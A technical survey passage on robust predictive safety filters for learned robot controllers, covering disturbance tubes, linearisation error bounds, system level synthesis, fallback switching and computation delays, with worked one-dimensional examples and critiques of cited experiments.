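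The matrix P_k determines the total penalty, from step k onward, for a deviation at step k. In the one-dimensional example, weighting deviations and corrections equally gives a gain of about −0.79 over a long horizon. But the regulator calculation does not include the terminal set or the input limits. If the designer weights corrections more than about 3.6 times as heavily as deviations, the gain's magnitude falls below 0.6 and the tube eventually becomes too large for the terminal set.

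In the fourth step the filter computes the tube with zonotopes. After the proposed action, the set of deviations is just the effect of one disturbance. Each later set is

E_{k+1} = (A_k + B_k K_k) E_k ⊕ G_k D ⊕ L_k,

where G_k is the derivative with respect to the disturbance and L_k is a box that contains the linearisation error. The first step has no such box, which is exact only if the disturbance enters the model linearly.

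Finally, the filter tests for failures. It enlarges each set by the car's outline, a rectangle of 0.5 by 0.2 metres, because E_k bounds only the position of a reference point. The enlarged sets must stay clear of the obstacles and the edges of the road, and the car's heading must stay within 90 degrees of the road's direction. The planned inputs plus any possible correction must stay within the limits on acceleration and steering speed.

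If all tests pass, the tracking controller can keep the car safe for H + 1 steps against every disturbance sequence in D, including the step that the task policy takes. Hsu and colleagues prove this by induction along the tube. For safety without a time limit, they also require the whole tube to enter a terminal set within the horizon. If a test fails, the filter falls back on the last plan that passed, as long as that plan has steps left.

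Poor gains, like a poor fallback, only cause more refusals. But the proof does depend on the model, D, and the boxes L_k.

### When the linear model is wrong

Feedback shrinks the deviation and therefore also the linearisation error, which grows roughly with the square of the deviation. Suppose again that curvature adds 0.5e² to the deviation in the one-dimensional example. With fixed inputs, the largest deviation after six steps was 2.02. With K = −0.7 it is 0.241, compared with 0.197 without curvature.

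Curvature can still make the check fail over a longer horizon. With K = −0.7, the tube exceeds the terminal set at step eight and levels off at 0.276. With a stronger gain of −1, it levels off at 0.137. If the disturbance bound rises above 0.125, the tube for K = −0.7 no longer levels off, although the linear part of the system still halves every deviation at each step. A fixed gain that stabilises the linear model therefore guarantees a bounded tube only when disturbances are small enough.

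In the ISAACS experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% in each dimension to account for linearisation error, instead of computing the boxes L_k. The method does not guarantee that 5% is enough. In the one-dimensional example with curvature, the enlarged bound of 0.105 gives a tube of at most 0.21. Over a long horizon, the check would accept a nominal trajectory that ends at 0.04, even though the real state could end near 0.316, outside the terminal set.

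A rough estimate for the car points to the same problem at low speed. Suppose the car is meant to drive straight ahead at speed v, and a constant disturbance pushes it sideways at 0.1 m/s, the bound in the filter experiment. The tracking controller can only stop the drift by turning the car about 0.1/v radians into the push, which slows its forward motion by about 0.005/v m/s. The linear model leaves out this loss because the cosine of a small angle has no linear term. The 5% allowance covers a loss of 0.005 m/s, which is just enough at 1 m/s but only half the loss at 0.5 m/s. The car's starting speeds in the experiment ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s.

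This would cause a crash only if the disturbance also held the car back at full strength during the sideways push and the obstacle were at the edge of the tube. The filter had no violations in its tests with a long enough horizon. But the theorem covers a filter with true bounds on the linearisation error, and the filter in the experiment is guaranteed to be safe only if the error never exceeds the allowance. The runtime check doesn't test this.

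A filter could check with little computation whether the linearisation error stays within its allowance. The box L_k depends only on the deviations and corrections possible at step k, which are already available when the filter computes E_{k+1}. The filter can bound the error over that set and either refuse the action if the bound exceeds the allowance or add the bound to the tube. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) instead confines the deviations to a set chosen in advance and treats the largest linearisation error over that set as an additional disturbance. Engineers can also compute one bound for all permitted states and inputs before deployment, but this makes the tube wider.

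The difficulty is to get a bound that is both sound and tight. By Taylor's theorem, the error in each component of the next state is

½ δᵀ H(ξ) δ,

where δ collects the deviations of the state and the input, and H(ξ) is the matrix of second derivatives at some unknown point ξ between the nominal point and the real one. Since ξ is unknown, a sound method has to bound H over the whole region. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, do this by moving from the nominal point to the real one along one coordinate at a time. Early in this path most coordinates still have their nominal values, so many of the second derivatives need bounds only over a smaller region. They prove that the result is never looser than the standard interval bound.

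On a graphics processor, their method took 0.36 milliseconds for a satellite with seven states and 0.94 milliseconds for a quadrotor with twelve. Estimating the error from 10,000 random samples took longer and can only underestimate it. Computation time is therefore no longer a good reason to leave the error out, though Fang and colleagues report that many solvers still do.

Including the error widened the satellite's tubes by only 4%, but the satellite is only mildly nonlinear, so this is probably close to the best case. The local method's tubes were on average 20% smaller than those from a bound computed once for the whole state space. Second derivatives are hard to bound when the model is a neural network, so Fang and colleagues enclose the network between two linear functions and compare their slopes with the linearisation. Their solver also recomputes the tracking gains along with the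 nominal trajectory, whereas ISAACS fixes the trajectory first and then uses the gains the regulator produces.

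## Optimising the tracking controller at every step

The linear-quadratic regulator in ISAACS ignores the input limits and the terminal set, so its gains can be poorly suited to the nominal trajectory. Li and colleagues instead search, in every control cycle, for the linear controller that gives the current nominal trajectory the lowest worst-case reach-avoid value. Searching over the gains directly would be hard, so they use system level synthesis, a change of variables that makes the problem convex. A solver can then find the best controller without getting stuck at a local optimum.

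### From gains to responses

Three steps of the one-dimensional system are enough to show why the gains are awkward unknowns. With gains K₁ and K₂ in successive steps, the first disturbance reaches the third step with a size of

0.1 · |(1.2 + K₁)(1.2 + K₂)|.

The set of good gains is not convex, because the two unknowns multiply each other. Growth factors of 3 and then 0 remove the disturbance completely, as do 0 and then 3, but their midpoint, 1.5 in both steps, makes the disturbance grow by a factor of 2.25.

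System level synthesis works with the effects of the gains instead. Let Φ_x(k, j) be the matrix that turns the disturbance of step j into a deviation at step k, and let Φ_u(k, j) be the matrix that turns it into a correction at step k. The deviation e_k and the correction c_k are then sums over all earlier disturbances:

e_k = Σ_{j<k} Φ_x(k, j) w_j and c_k = Σ_{j<k} Φ_u(k, j) w_j.

Every entry of w_j lies between −1 and 1, and a diagonal matrix S_j holds the actual size of the disturbance. The responses have to obey the dynamics:

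Φ_x(j+1, j) = S_j,

Φ_x(k+1, j) = A_k Φ_x(k, j) + B_k Φ_u(k, j).

The first line describes the disturbance when it arrives, and the second describes how it spreads. Stacking all steps into large matrices gives a single equation,

[ I − ZA, −ZB ] [ Φ_x ; Φ_u ] = S,

where Z shifts everything by one step. The equation is affine: Φ_x and Φ_u never multiply each other.

Every linear tracking controller that uses only present and past deviations produces responses that satisfy this equation. Conversely, any responses that satisfy it belong to such a controller, and the filter recovers the gains with

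K = Φ_u Φ_x⁻¹.

The inverse exists because Φ_x is lower triangular, with the disturbance sizes on its diagonal. K is also lower triangular, so a correction can depend on earlier deviations as well as the current one. This makes the controller more flexible than the regulator in ISAACS, which uses only the current deviation.

### Two steps by hand

In the one-dimensional system, each disturbance has size 0.1. With a gain of −0.7, the first disturbance causes a deviation of 0.1 at step one and a correction of −0.07. At step two, the remaining deviation is 1.2 × 0.1 − 0.07 = 0.05, and the second disturbance adds 0.1. The rows of Φ_x are therefore (0.1, 0) and (0.05, 0.1), and the rows of Φ_u are (−0.07, 0) and (−0.035, −0.07).

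The largest deviation at step two is the sum of the absolute values in the second row of Φ_x:

0.1 · |1.2 − 0.7| + 0.1 = 0.15.

The tube formula 0.2(1 − 0.5²) gives the same number. We recover the gains by multiplying Φ_u by the inverse of Φ_x, which has rows (10, 0) and (−5, 10). The resulting matrix has −0.7 on the diagonal and zero below it, so this controller does not use the older deviation, as expected for a fixed gain.

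An optimiser can now treat the first correction as an unknown. Suppose the nominal state after the first step is 0.1 and the fallback has already fixed the next input. The best correction depends on how much of the available force that input leaves unused.

| Planned input | Gain with the smallest final deviation | Largest final deviation | Range of final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.35 to 0.09 |
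| −0.18 | −0.7 | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.09 |
| −0.13 | −1.2 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.09 |

The optimiser uses all the force it is free to use and doesn't need a designer to pick weights. But it can't repair a greedy plan. If the fallback brakes fully, the state may still overshoot to −0.35, which is outside the terminal set.

### The cone programme

For a nonlinear system, the disturbance includes the linearisation error, so its size depends on the deviations and corrections. Li and colleagues treat the disturbance sizes as unknowns too and solve for everything at once. The resulting problem is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem whose constraints can be linear or can limit the length of a vector. It has four groups of constraints.

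The first group is the affine equation for the responses.

The second group makes each disturbance size large enough. For state variable i at step k, and for every corner d of the disturbance set,

s_{k,i} ≥ λ_k μ_i + |g_i(z_k, v_k) d| + (change in g_i d caused by deviations and corrections).

The term λ_k μ_i covers the linearisation error. The next term is the disturbance at the nominal point, and the last allows for the disturbance growing as the system moves away from that point. Checking only the corners is enough because the right-hand side is convex in d, so its maximum over a polytope lies at a corner. A box of three disturbances has eight corners, but a box of twelve has 4,096, which would make the programme much larger.

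The third group bounds the curvature. The constant μ_i is half the largest second-order change of state variable i over the whole constraint set, so the linearisation error is at most μ_i times the square of the largest entry in the deviation and the correction. The programme uses η_k as a bound on that entry and needs λ_k to be at least η_k². It expresses this as

‖( (λ_k − 1)/2, η_k )‖ ≤ (λ_k + 1)/2.

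Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves η_k² ≤ λ_k. This is the only nonlinear constraint apart from those with absolute values, which a solver can rewrite in linear form.

The fourth group tightens the limits on states, inputs and the final state:

- H_x z_k + ‖H_x Φ_x(k)‖₁ − h_x ≤ V at every step;
- R z_T + ‖R Φ_x(T)‖₁ − r ≤ V at the end, where Rx ≤ r describes the terminal set;
- H_u v_k + ‖H_u Φ_u(k)‖₁ − h_u ≤ 0 for every input after the first.

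Here Φ_x(k) collects all the responses at step k. The norm ‖·‖₁ sums absolute values, as in the two-step calculation, and each inequality holds row by row. The solver then minimises V.

Li and colleagues include the input limit on the proposed action in V instead of enforcing it separately. An action beyond the actuators' range therefore gets a positive V, and the filter rejects it. An action exactly at the limit has a V of at least zero, so a tiny rounding error in the solver could make V positive and cause the filter to reject a safe action.

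The optimisation is convex only because the fallback has already fixed the nominal trajectory, so the matrices A_k and B_k, the states z_k and the inputs v_k are constants. If the solver could also change the trajectory, A_k would vary with z_k, and A_k Φ_x(k, j) would be a product of two unknowns.

Fixing the trajectory also ensures that the programme has a solution whenever the planned inputs respect their limits, because the solver can set every correction to zero and compute the disturbance sizes forward in time. This solution is the open-loop check. Regulator gains that respect the input limits also give a solution. So, for the same trajectory and error bounds, the optimised controller certifies at least as much as the open-loop check or any such regulator.

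### Why a value of zero or below is a proof

The disturbance sizes depend on the deviations, which in turn depend on the disturbances. The proof avoids circularity by working forward in time.

The real and nominal states coincide at the start, so only g(z₀, v₀)d₀ acts on the system, and the first disturbance size covers it for every d₀ in D. If the computed sizes cover everything that happens before step k, then the deviation at step k is one of those the responses allow, and no entry of the deviation or the correction exceeds η_k. The linearisation error is therefore at most λ_k μ, so the computed size for step k also covers that step. By induction, the computed sizes cover every step of the horizon.

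Since the responses contain every possible deviation, the tightened limits bound the reach-avoid value of every path the tracking controller can produce. If V is zero or below, the system stays within its constraints and reaches the terminal set under every disturbance realisation, including those that no simulation has tried.

The curvature bound holds only inside the constraint set, and the state is guaranteed to stay there if V is zero or below. Li and colleagues state the theorem for any V, but when V is positive, the real state could enter a region with stronger curvature, and the state's value could then exceed V. This is harmless because the filter rejects the action whenever V is positive.

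### The pendulum experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor holds near the upright position. The pendulum's angular acceleration, in radians per second squared, is 15 times the sine of its angle from upright plus 3 times the motor torque in newton-metres. The torque limit is 5 newton-metres. The pendulum must stay within 60 degrees of upright and below 2 radians per second, and the terminal set is a box of 15 degrees and 0.5 radians per second.

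The horizon is 25 steps of 0.05 seconds. The model includes the two disturbances of up to 0.01 from the open-loop estimate and a third disturbance of up to 0.001 that multiplies the torque.

They solved the cone programme at 2,400 starting states on a 40-by-60 grid and used the fallback's own action as the proposal. The experiment therefore measures which states the filter can certify, not how often it would override a task policy. For comparison, they computed the maximal safe set with a Hamilton-Jacobi solver.

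The certified set was very close to the maximal one. It missed only some states where the pendulum leans far to one side and is still falling that way, probably because recovery from there takes almost all the torque and leaves little for corrections. With the fallback trained for speed, the same amount of data and the same cone programme gave a much smaller set, so the optimised controller did not make up for a poorly chosen trajectory.

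The researchers also ran full robust predictive control, which optimises the trajectory and the tracking controller together. The set of states for which it found a plan matched the maximal safe set almost exactly, but the computation took far longer. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it only tests whether a plan exists, by minimising the total constraint violation.

| Method | Mean time | Standard deviation | Longest time |
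|---|---|---|---|
| Cone programme, trajectory fixed | 0.145 s | 0.023 s | 0.256 s |
| Full robust predictive control | 5.20 s | 7.95 s | 42.2 s |
| Its feasibility test | 4.37 s | 0.57 s | 6.77 s |

By these figures, the cone programme is about 36 times as fast as full predictive control and 30 times as fast as the feasibility test. Li and colleagues put the factor at 40 to 50, which doesn't match their table. Predictive control took longest for states outside the maximal safe set, because the solver was slow to establish that no plan exists.

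A more serious problem is that the control step lasts only 0.05 seconds. The average check takes almost three control steps and the slowest more than five, so this implementation couldn't have run in real time even on a pendulum.

The test also used only small disturbances. At full torque, the motor accelerates the pendulum at 15 radians per second squared, while the disturbances change that acceleration by at most 0.015. Feedback was still needed, since small errors grow quickly near the upright position. But a result near the maximum under such small disturbances doesn't show how well the method works under large ones. Li and colleagues show the sets only as a plot, for one system with two state variables, which is small enough for a Hamilton-Jacobi solver to compute the exact answer.

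### Optimising the trajectory as well

For linear systems, a filter can optimise the trajectory and the controller together without losing convexity. A and B are the same everywhere, so moving the trajectory doesn't change how deviations spread. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) built such a filter in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*. It finds the trajectory and the responses to disturbances that keep the first input as close as possible to the task policy's proposal. If the disturbance is simply added to the state, this optimisation problem is a quadratic program.

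The 2022 filter shows that such a convex formulation is possible for a linear model with known coefficients and an added disturbance. Li and colleagues write that it is impossible for robust predictive control "even in the linear system case", but they cite work on linear models with uncertain coefficients.

Leeman and colleagues tested the filter on a double integrator, a model of a mass pushed along a line by a force, with a ten-step horizon. The input limit was 3, and disturbances of up to 0.3 acted on both position and velocity, so this was a harder test of robustness than the pendulum. The certified set was nearly maximal and significantly larger than that of Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear filter, whose tracking gain is fixed in advance. The new filter also changed unsafe inputs less, but it took 65.7 milliseconds on average, while the fixed-gain filter took 4.8.

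They also designed a version that needs no optimisation during operation. Before deployment, a linear program finds the largest box of states from which one stored controller can always return the system to the box within the horizon. The state may leave the box on the way, provided it stays within the constraints. In each cycle, the filter checks only whether the proposed action keeps the next state in the box for every disturbance, and starts the stored controller if it does not. This takes 0.031 milliseconds, about 2,000 times less than the full version. However, the certified set is smaller, partly because a box fits the maximal safe set poorly.

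For nonlinear systems, the optimisation problem is no longer convex. In *Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis*, Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2023) optimise the trajectory, the responses and the bound on the linearisation error in one nonconvex problem. The optimiser can then move the trajectory to where the model is less curved, or leave more input free for corrections. Li and colleagues took their curvature bound from this method and used a version of the method for uncertain model parameters as the slow comparison in the pendulum experiment. Their contribution was to let a trained network supply the trajectory, so that only the convex part has to be solved during the control cycle.

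In *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization*, Chen, Chee and colleagues (2023) avoid second derivatives when the model is a neural network. They simulate a reference trajectory, for example under the task policy, and draw a small box around each point. In each box, a verification tool bounds the network's output between two linear functions. The average of the two becomes the linear model, and half the gap between them becomes part of the disturbance. System level synthesis then optimises the inputs and the feedback for this linear model.

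The size of the resulting convex problem doesn't depend on the size of the network. The size of the boxes matters a lot, because large boxes make the linear functions loose and small ones leave the state and the input little room to move. The filter also has no terminal set, and Chen and colleagues leave the construction of one for a network model to future work. The filter allows constraint violations at a penalty so that the problem always has a solution. It certifies safety only when all violations are zero, and only up to the end of the horizon.

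### Faster solvers

General-purpose solvers don't use much of the structure in these problems. For a horizon of T steps, the responses consist of T(T + 1)/2 pairs of matrices. With T = 25, that means 1,950 unknowns for the pendulum and 62,400 for a drone with twelve states and four inputs.

*Fast System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the response to one disturbance doesn't depend on the response to another. Its solver first computes the trajectory with the current safety margins and identifies the margins that worsen the objective most. It then recomputes the responses, giving those margins more weight, and repeats both steps. For each disturbance, recomputing the response is an ordinary regulator problem, which a backward recursion like the one in ISAACS solves. The computation per round grows with the square of the horizon and the cube of the number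 of states and inputs.

*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) applied the solver to nonlinear systems. For a simulated rocket landing with 17 states, 4 inputs and a 15-step horizon, one round took 19.7 milliseconds on a laptop, within the 50-millisecond control step. Computing the trajectory took 17.5 milliseconds of that, and computing the feedback took only 1.0. With a 40-step horizon, a round took about 134 milliseconds, which is too slow for that control step. Even with a ten-step horizon, a processor built for spacecraft needed 2.8 seconds for the trajectory alone.

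The paper proves that its controller always satisfies the constraints, but the rocket simulation drops several conditions of the proof. It sets the curvature bound to zero, leaves out the terminal constraints and runs one round per control step instead of iterating until the solution converges. For a smaller system, a cart balancing a pole, Leeman and colleagues kept the full formulation but estimated the curvature by sampling, which can miss the maximum. They report that a general-purpose solver took 5.4 seconds on the cart, over a thousand times longer than theirs, but that solver ran until it converged, while the timings listed for their own cover a single round.

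Graphics processors speed up the computation, especially when the horizon is long. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) replaces the step-by-step recursion with one that merges neighbouring steps in pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on. A horizon of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds of merging, and the processor handles all the pairs in a round at the same time. Fang and Chou compared this solver, GPU-SLS, with the 2024 one on a simulated car.

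| Horizon | Fast SLS (2024) | GPU-SLS (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 ms | 9 ms |
| 25 steps | 65 ms | 11 ms |
| 100 steps | 630 ms | 27 ms |
| 1,000 steps | 189 s | 0.8 s |

The gain is modest at the short horizons most filters use. The graphics processor matters more for large systems. In simulation, the solver planned for a humanoid robot with 75 states.

Fang and Chou also tested a real four-legged robot with 61 states, at 50 control steps per second. In one run, the robot used only the nominal planner, without margins for disturbances, and walked between two obstacles without touching them. Computation took 16 milliseconds on average. In another run, the full method steered the robot around a single obstacle, and the robot stayed inside the computed tube throughout. The second run shows that the method can compute the tube in real time for a robot with 61 states, but one successful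 walk is weak evidence of robustness.

In simulation, the full method had no collisions in 31 runs with a small drone, while ordinary predictive control collided in 6. Even if the runs were independent, 31 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%. No proof rules out such failures either, because Fang and Chou leave the linearisation error out of their tubes. They note that a formal bound is possible but would make the method more conservative.

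These solvers weaken the original argument for fixing the trajectory, which was speed. Joint optimisation took seconds for a pendulum in 2023, but with these shortcuts it now takes milliseconds for much larger systems. The remaining argument is reliability, because a nonconvex solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists, whereas the cone programme always returns the best controller for its trajectory.

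The same solvers could probably speed up the cone programme. Computing the feedback took a small fraction of the time in the rocket simulation and about 3% in Fang and Chou's drone simulation. A filter with a fixed trajectory needs to compute only the feedback, but it would have to repeat that computation several times because the disturbance sizes in Li and colleagues' programme depend on the responses.

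### What a global curvature bound costs

The constant μ describes the most curved point in the whole constraint set, but the filter applies it everywhere.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the linearisation error is at most μ times the square of the deviation or the correction, whichever is larger. The results in the table are for a gain of −1.2, the best use of the input limits, and the horizon that certifies the most.

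| Curvature bound μ | Certified set reaches up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.44 |

The loss accelerates because errors and deviations enlarge each other. Above μ ≈ 1.74, the tube no longer levels off, and only short horizons remain usable. If the strong curvature occurs only near |x| = 1, where a safe system never goes, the filter loses these states unnecessarily.

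The bound is also loose because it depends on the largest entry of the deviation and the correction together, whatever their units. The pendulum's acceleration is linear in the torque, so a torque correction adds almost no linearisation error, but the bound still includes it. If the pendulum leans 0.01 radians off its nominal trajectory, holding it there takes about 0.05 newton-metres. The filter then squares 0.05 instead of 0.01 and allows for an error 25 times too large, about 0.0008 radians per second in each step, which is as much as the largest real disturbance. Measuring torque in units of ten newton-metres would remove most of this excess without changing the physical system.

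The pendulum's certified set was still close to the maximum because the disturbances were small. Disturbances ten times as large would make deviations at least ten times as large and increase the allowance for linearisation error a hundredfold.

The cone programme could use a local curvature bound and stay convex. The filter could draw a box around each point of the nominal trajectory, bound the curvature only inside that box, and add the linear constraint that η_k stays within it. The method of Fang, Shen and colleagues is fast enough for this. However, the programme would no longer always have a solution. If the boxes were too small for the deviations, the filter would have to enlarge them and try again, or reject the action.

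## Switching between the learned action, the stored fallback and the terminal controller

When a filter rejects an action, it has to apply another one in the same control cycle. It takes the replacement from a plan stored in an earlier cycle. Every successful check produces a complete plan for returning to the terminal set, and the filter keeps the latest plan until another check succeeds. Li and colleagues write this procedure as a loop. In the version below, T is the horizon and k is the next step of the stored plan.

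1. Measure the state and read the task policy's proposed action.
2. Extend that action to a nominal trajectory with the fallback policy, and compute the bound V on the worst reach-avoid value.
3. If V is zero or below, apply the proposed action. Store the nominal states, the planned inputs and the tracking gains, and set k to 1.
4. If V is positive and k is below T, apply the stored input v_k plus its feedback correction, and raise k by one.
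5. If V is positive and k equals T, apply the terminal controller.

The filter checks the task policy's proposal in every cycle, so the policy regains control as soon as a proposal passes. The filter must also record every deviation since it stored the plan, because the optimised corrections can depend on older deviations.

Li and colleagues start the terminal controller one step later, after k = T, but their check does not cover that extra step. In the one-dimensional example, the 13-step plan from x = 0.7 can end at −0.185, inside the terminal set. If braking continues for one more step, the state can reach −0.292, where the terminal controller u = −x requires an input of 0.292, above the limit of 0.25.

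### Why the constraints hold for all time

The proof is by induction on the control cycles. At the start of every cycle after the first, either the state lies in the stored plan's tube at step k, or the terminal controller has run without interruption since the state was in the terminal set. The constraints hold in both cases.

The first check succeeds by assumption, so after the first action the state lies in the tube at step 1. In any later cycle there are three possibilities:

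- The new check passes. The new plan starts at the measured state, so the next state lies in the new tube at step 1 for every d in D.
- The check fails and k is below T. The old check covered every disturbance realisation up to step T, so the stored input and its correction take the state into the old tube at step k + 1.
- The check fails and k equals T, or the terminal controller is already running. The last part of the tube lies inside the terminal set, so the terminal controller can take over there and keep the constraints satisfied from then on.

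Any number of checks can fail in a row without endangering the system, because the stored tube contains every state the system can reach under a disturbance in D.

The proof needs four assumptions. The first check has to succeed, which an operator can ensure by switching the machine on inside the terminal set. D and the bound on the linearisation error have to be correct. The state measurement has to be accurate. If the sensor reads 0.5 when the true state is 0.55, the input u = 0 can take the state to 0.76, outside the maximal safe set. The result of each check has to arrive in time, or the filter has to treat a missing result as a failed check.

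### One decision in the one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is x = 0.5. The table shows three proposals, with the tracking gain of −0.7 and a fallback that makes the best use of the remaining input.

| Proposal | Highest possible next state | Ideal filter | 14-step check | 10-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.8 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 0 | 0.7 | passes | passes | refuses |
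| −0.1 | 0.6 | passes | passes | passes |

The input +0.1 may carry the state past 0.75, which is unacceptable at any horizon. A disturbance-free check would accept the input because the predicted next state is only 0.7.

The input 0 is safe, but returning from 0.7 takes up to 13 steps, or 14 including the proposed action. After 14 steps the worst-case state is 0.215, so V = 0.215 − 0.25 = −0.035 and the action passes. After ten steps the worst-case state is still 0.492, so V = 0.242 and a filter that checks at that point overrides a safe action.

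Suppose the 14-step filter passes u = 0, the disturbance is +0.1, and the task policy proposes 0 again at x = 0.7. That input could take the state to 0.94, so the filter rejects it and uses the stored plan. The plan predicted a state of 0.6 and set an input of −0.18. The actual state is 0.1 higher, which adds a correction of −0.07 and brings the input to −0.25, or full braking.

The switching rule that Hsu and colleagues published for ISAACS includes only the correction in its fallback case. An implementation has to add the planned input, because their proof bounds the sum of the two. Applying the correction of −0.07 alone would let the state rise from 0.7 to 0.87.

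### What changes without a terminal set

Without a terminal set, the ISAACS guarantee lasts only H + 1 steps from the latest successful check. If no check succeeds before the plan runs out, the learned fallback takes over with no guarantee.

At x = 0.5, a nine-step check without a terminal set would accept the input +0.1. If the disturbance then stays at +0.1, the state rises to 0.8, and from there every further nine-step check fails, even for full braking. As the original check guaranteed, the stored plan keeps the state within its limit through step nine, when it reaches 0.965. The system violates the constraint at step ten, which that check did not cover.

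A longer horizon reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With 14 steps, the check certifies states up to 0.77 without a terminal set and up to 0.71 with one. The maximal safe set ends at 0.75.

### Switching or changing the action slightly

Switching can change the action more than necessary. At x = 0.5, the proposed +0.1 only has to be lowered to +0.05 to be safe, or to about +0.003 to pass the 14-step check, but a switching filter may apply full braking instead.

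Finding the smallest change to the proposed action requires a search over actions and often over whole trajectories, whereas switching needs one test. As a compromise, the filter can test several weakened versions of the proposal in parallel and apply the passing version closest to the original. Each passing version comes with its own stored plan, so the proof still holds.

Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle faster than the robot repeatedly swept through and the only shelter was a side pocket. A backup-based barrier filter, which applies the admissible input closest to the task policy's proposed action, left that action unchanged in 28.8% of steps and took 10.3 milliseconds per step. Model predictive shielding, which switches, left it unchanged in 55.3% of steps and took 1.3 milliseconds per step. This measure puts the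 barrier filter at a disadvantage, because it counts a tiny change the same as a complete override. Neither filter got the robot to its goal.

The gatekeeper method switches as late as is safe, and it kept the task policy in control for 87.5% of steps. In this test, the timing of the switch mattered more than the choice between switching and modifying the policy's actions. The figures are averages over only five trials, and the model had no disturbances.

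A filter that changes the action only slightly can also get stuck when the task policy is heading for a dead end. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, consider a policy that suggests several weighted trajectories. Their filter looks for a safe trajectory that is likely under the whole weighted mixture, so it doesn't necessarily make the smallest change to one action. In simulated parking, four learned policies each aimed for a different space. When a wall blocked the side with the highest weights, a filter that stayed close to the highest-weighted trajectory stopped at the wall in all 50 runs. The mixture filter, with a 20-step horizon, turned towards another space and parked in all 50.

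No filtered run had a collision in testing, but there is no proof that the filter always prevents collisions. The filter has no disturbance set and no terminal set, and Jun and Joa state that a solution at one step doesn't guarantee one at the next. Computation took about 80 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond step, so a disturbance check would have to fit into the remaining 20.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues for plain switching on small processors. It favours Simplex, which hands control from an advanced controller to a verified backup, because barrier-function filters need online optimisation and tend to chatter. Switching filters can chatter too, as the section on faults below shows.

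### When the check takes too long

The pendulum check of Li and colleagues took 0.145 seconds on average, almost three control steps. If the filter treated late results as refusals, it would still be safe, but after the first action it would follow the stored plan for just over a second and then run the terminal controller, never returning control to the task policy.

Applying an input whose approval arrives late is dangerous because the state may have changed since the check. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the filter approves u = 0 for x = 0.5, but the state has moved to 0.7 by the time the input takes effect. The next state can then be 0.94.

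The solver can stop as soon as it finds a valid solution of the cone programme with V at or below zero, without finding the best controller. Stopping early doesn't reduce safety, because the filter only checks whether V can be zero or below, and any such solution proves that it can.

In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) account for a known delay in a barrier filter on a linear system. The filter applies each input 0.05 seconds after measuring the state used to compute it. They bound how much the barrier condition can worsen during the delay and tighten the condition by more than that bound. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the tightened filters never violated the barrier condition. A filter without the tightening violated it temporarily, though the spacecraft stayed in the safe set.

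The tightening used 94% of the margin the thrusters could provide. Under the paper's formula, a delay of more than about 0.057 seconds would leave no valid tightening if the other settings stayed the same. A slow processor can therefore make a guarantee impossible, even if its delay is perfectly predictable.

The gatekeeper method can run its check only every L steps. After a search, it stores how long the task policy may safely continue, then counts that time down until the next search. With disturbances, each check has to approve L task actions at once, and the deviations grow over those steps. If the task policy keeps proposing u = 0 in the one-dimensional example, an ideal filter that checks every step accepts this up to |x| = 0.54. The limit falls to 0.22 if the filter has to approve three steps together, and it can't approve six even at the origin. The slowest pendulum check would require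 six steps.

The guarantee still holds, but the filter becomes much more conservative. Adding tracking corrections to the task policy's actions would limit the deviations, but it would also change those actions. Each check also has to start before the previous approval expires, so it has to cover every state the system might be in when the result arrives.

The filter in *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) first tests the proposed action and runs its optimisation only if the test fails. On a simulated pair of water tanks, it was 66% faster than an earlier filter that optimised at every step. In a building simulation, the task policy saved energy by keeping the temperature close to the comfort limit, so the optimisation ran at every step. Testing first therefore lowers the average computing load, but the processor still has to be fast enough to run the optimisation for many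 steps in a row.

The guarantee still holds if the terminal condition is robust to the disturbances. For the tanks, the researchers tested this on 10,000 sampled states, which is evidence that the condition holds but doesn't prove it.

Ogri and colleagues call the solver when the safety margin gets low or the current input differs too much from the task policy's output. This cut solver calls in the spacecraft simulation from 2,401 to 142, only four of which were for safety. Their proof requires exact state measurements and a known limit on computing time.

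In the filter of Li and colleagues, the check takes most of the computation, so skipping it requires a faster test that is also sound. In the one-dimensional example, if 1.2x + u lies between −0.15 and 0.15, the next state is in the terminal set for every admissible disturbance. The filter can then pass the action immediately and set k to T, so that the terminal controller is ready if the next check fails. A learned value can't replace this test because it sometimes rates unsafe states as safe.

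*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a trained network whose layers imitate the iterations of a solver for quadratic programs. Ten iterations were usually enough. For a cart balancing a pole, the network needed about 60,000 operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional predictive filter. Under the strongest noise, the network had no violations in 100 simulated episodes, while the conventional filter's solver reported that no solution existed.

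Yin and colleagues also derive a test that can certify the trained filter for every state in a chosen set and every proposed action. The test assumes a linear system with no disturbance and a solver that runs until it converges. The certificate therefore does not cover the disturbances in D, and the action the network outputs after ten iterations may differ from the converged action that was certified.

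If a network only suggested the tracking gains, it could save time without weakening the proof. The filter would compute the tube for those gains, as ISAACS does, and would refuse the action if the suggestion was bad. Lee and Borrelli already learn feedback gains offline for their car-following planner, though not for a guarantee against every disturbance.

### Runtime faults and their traces in the log

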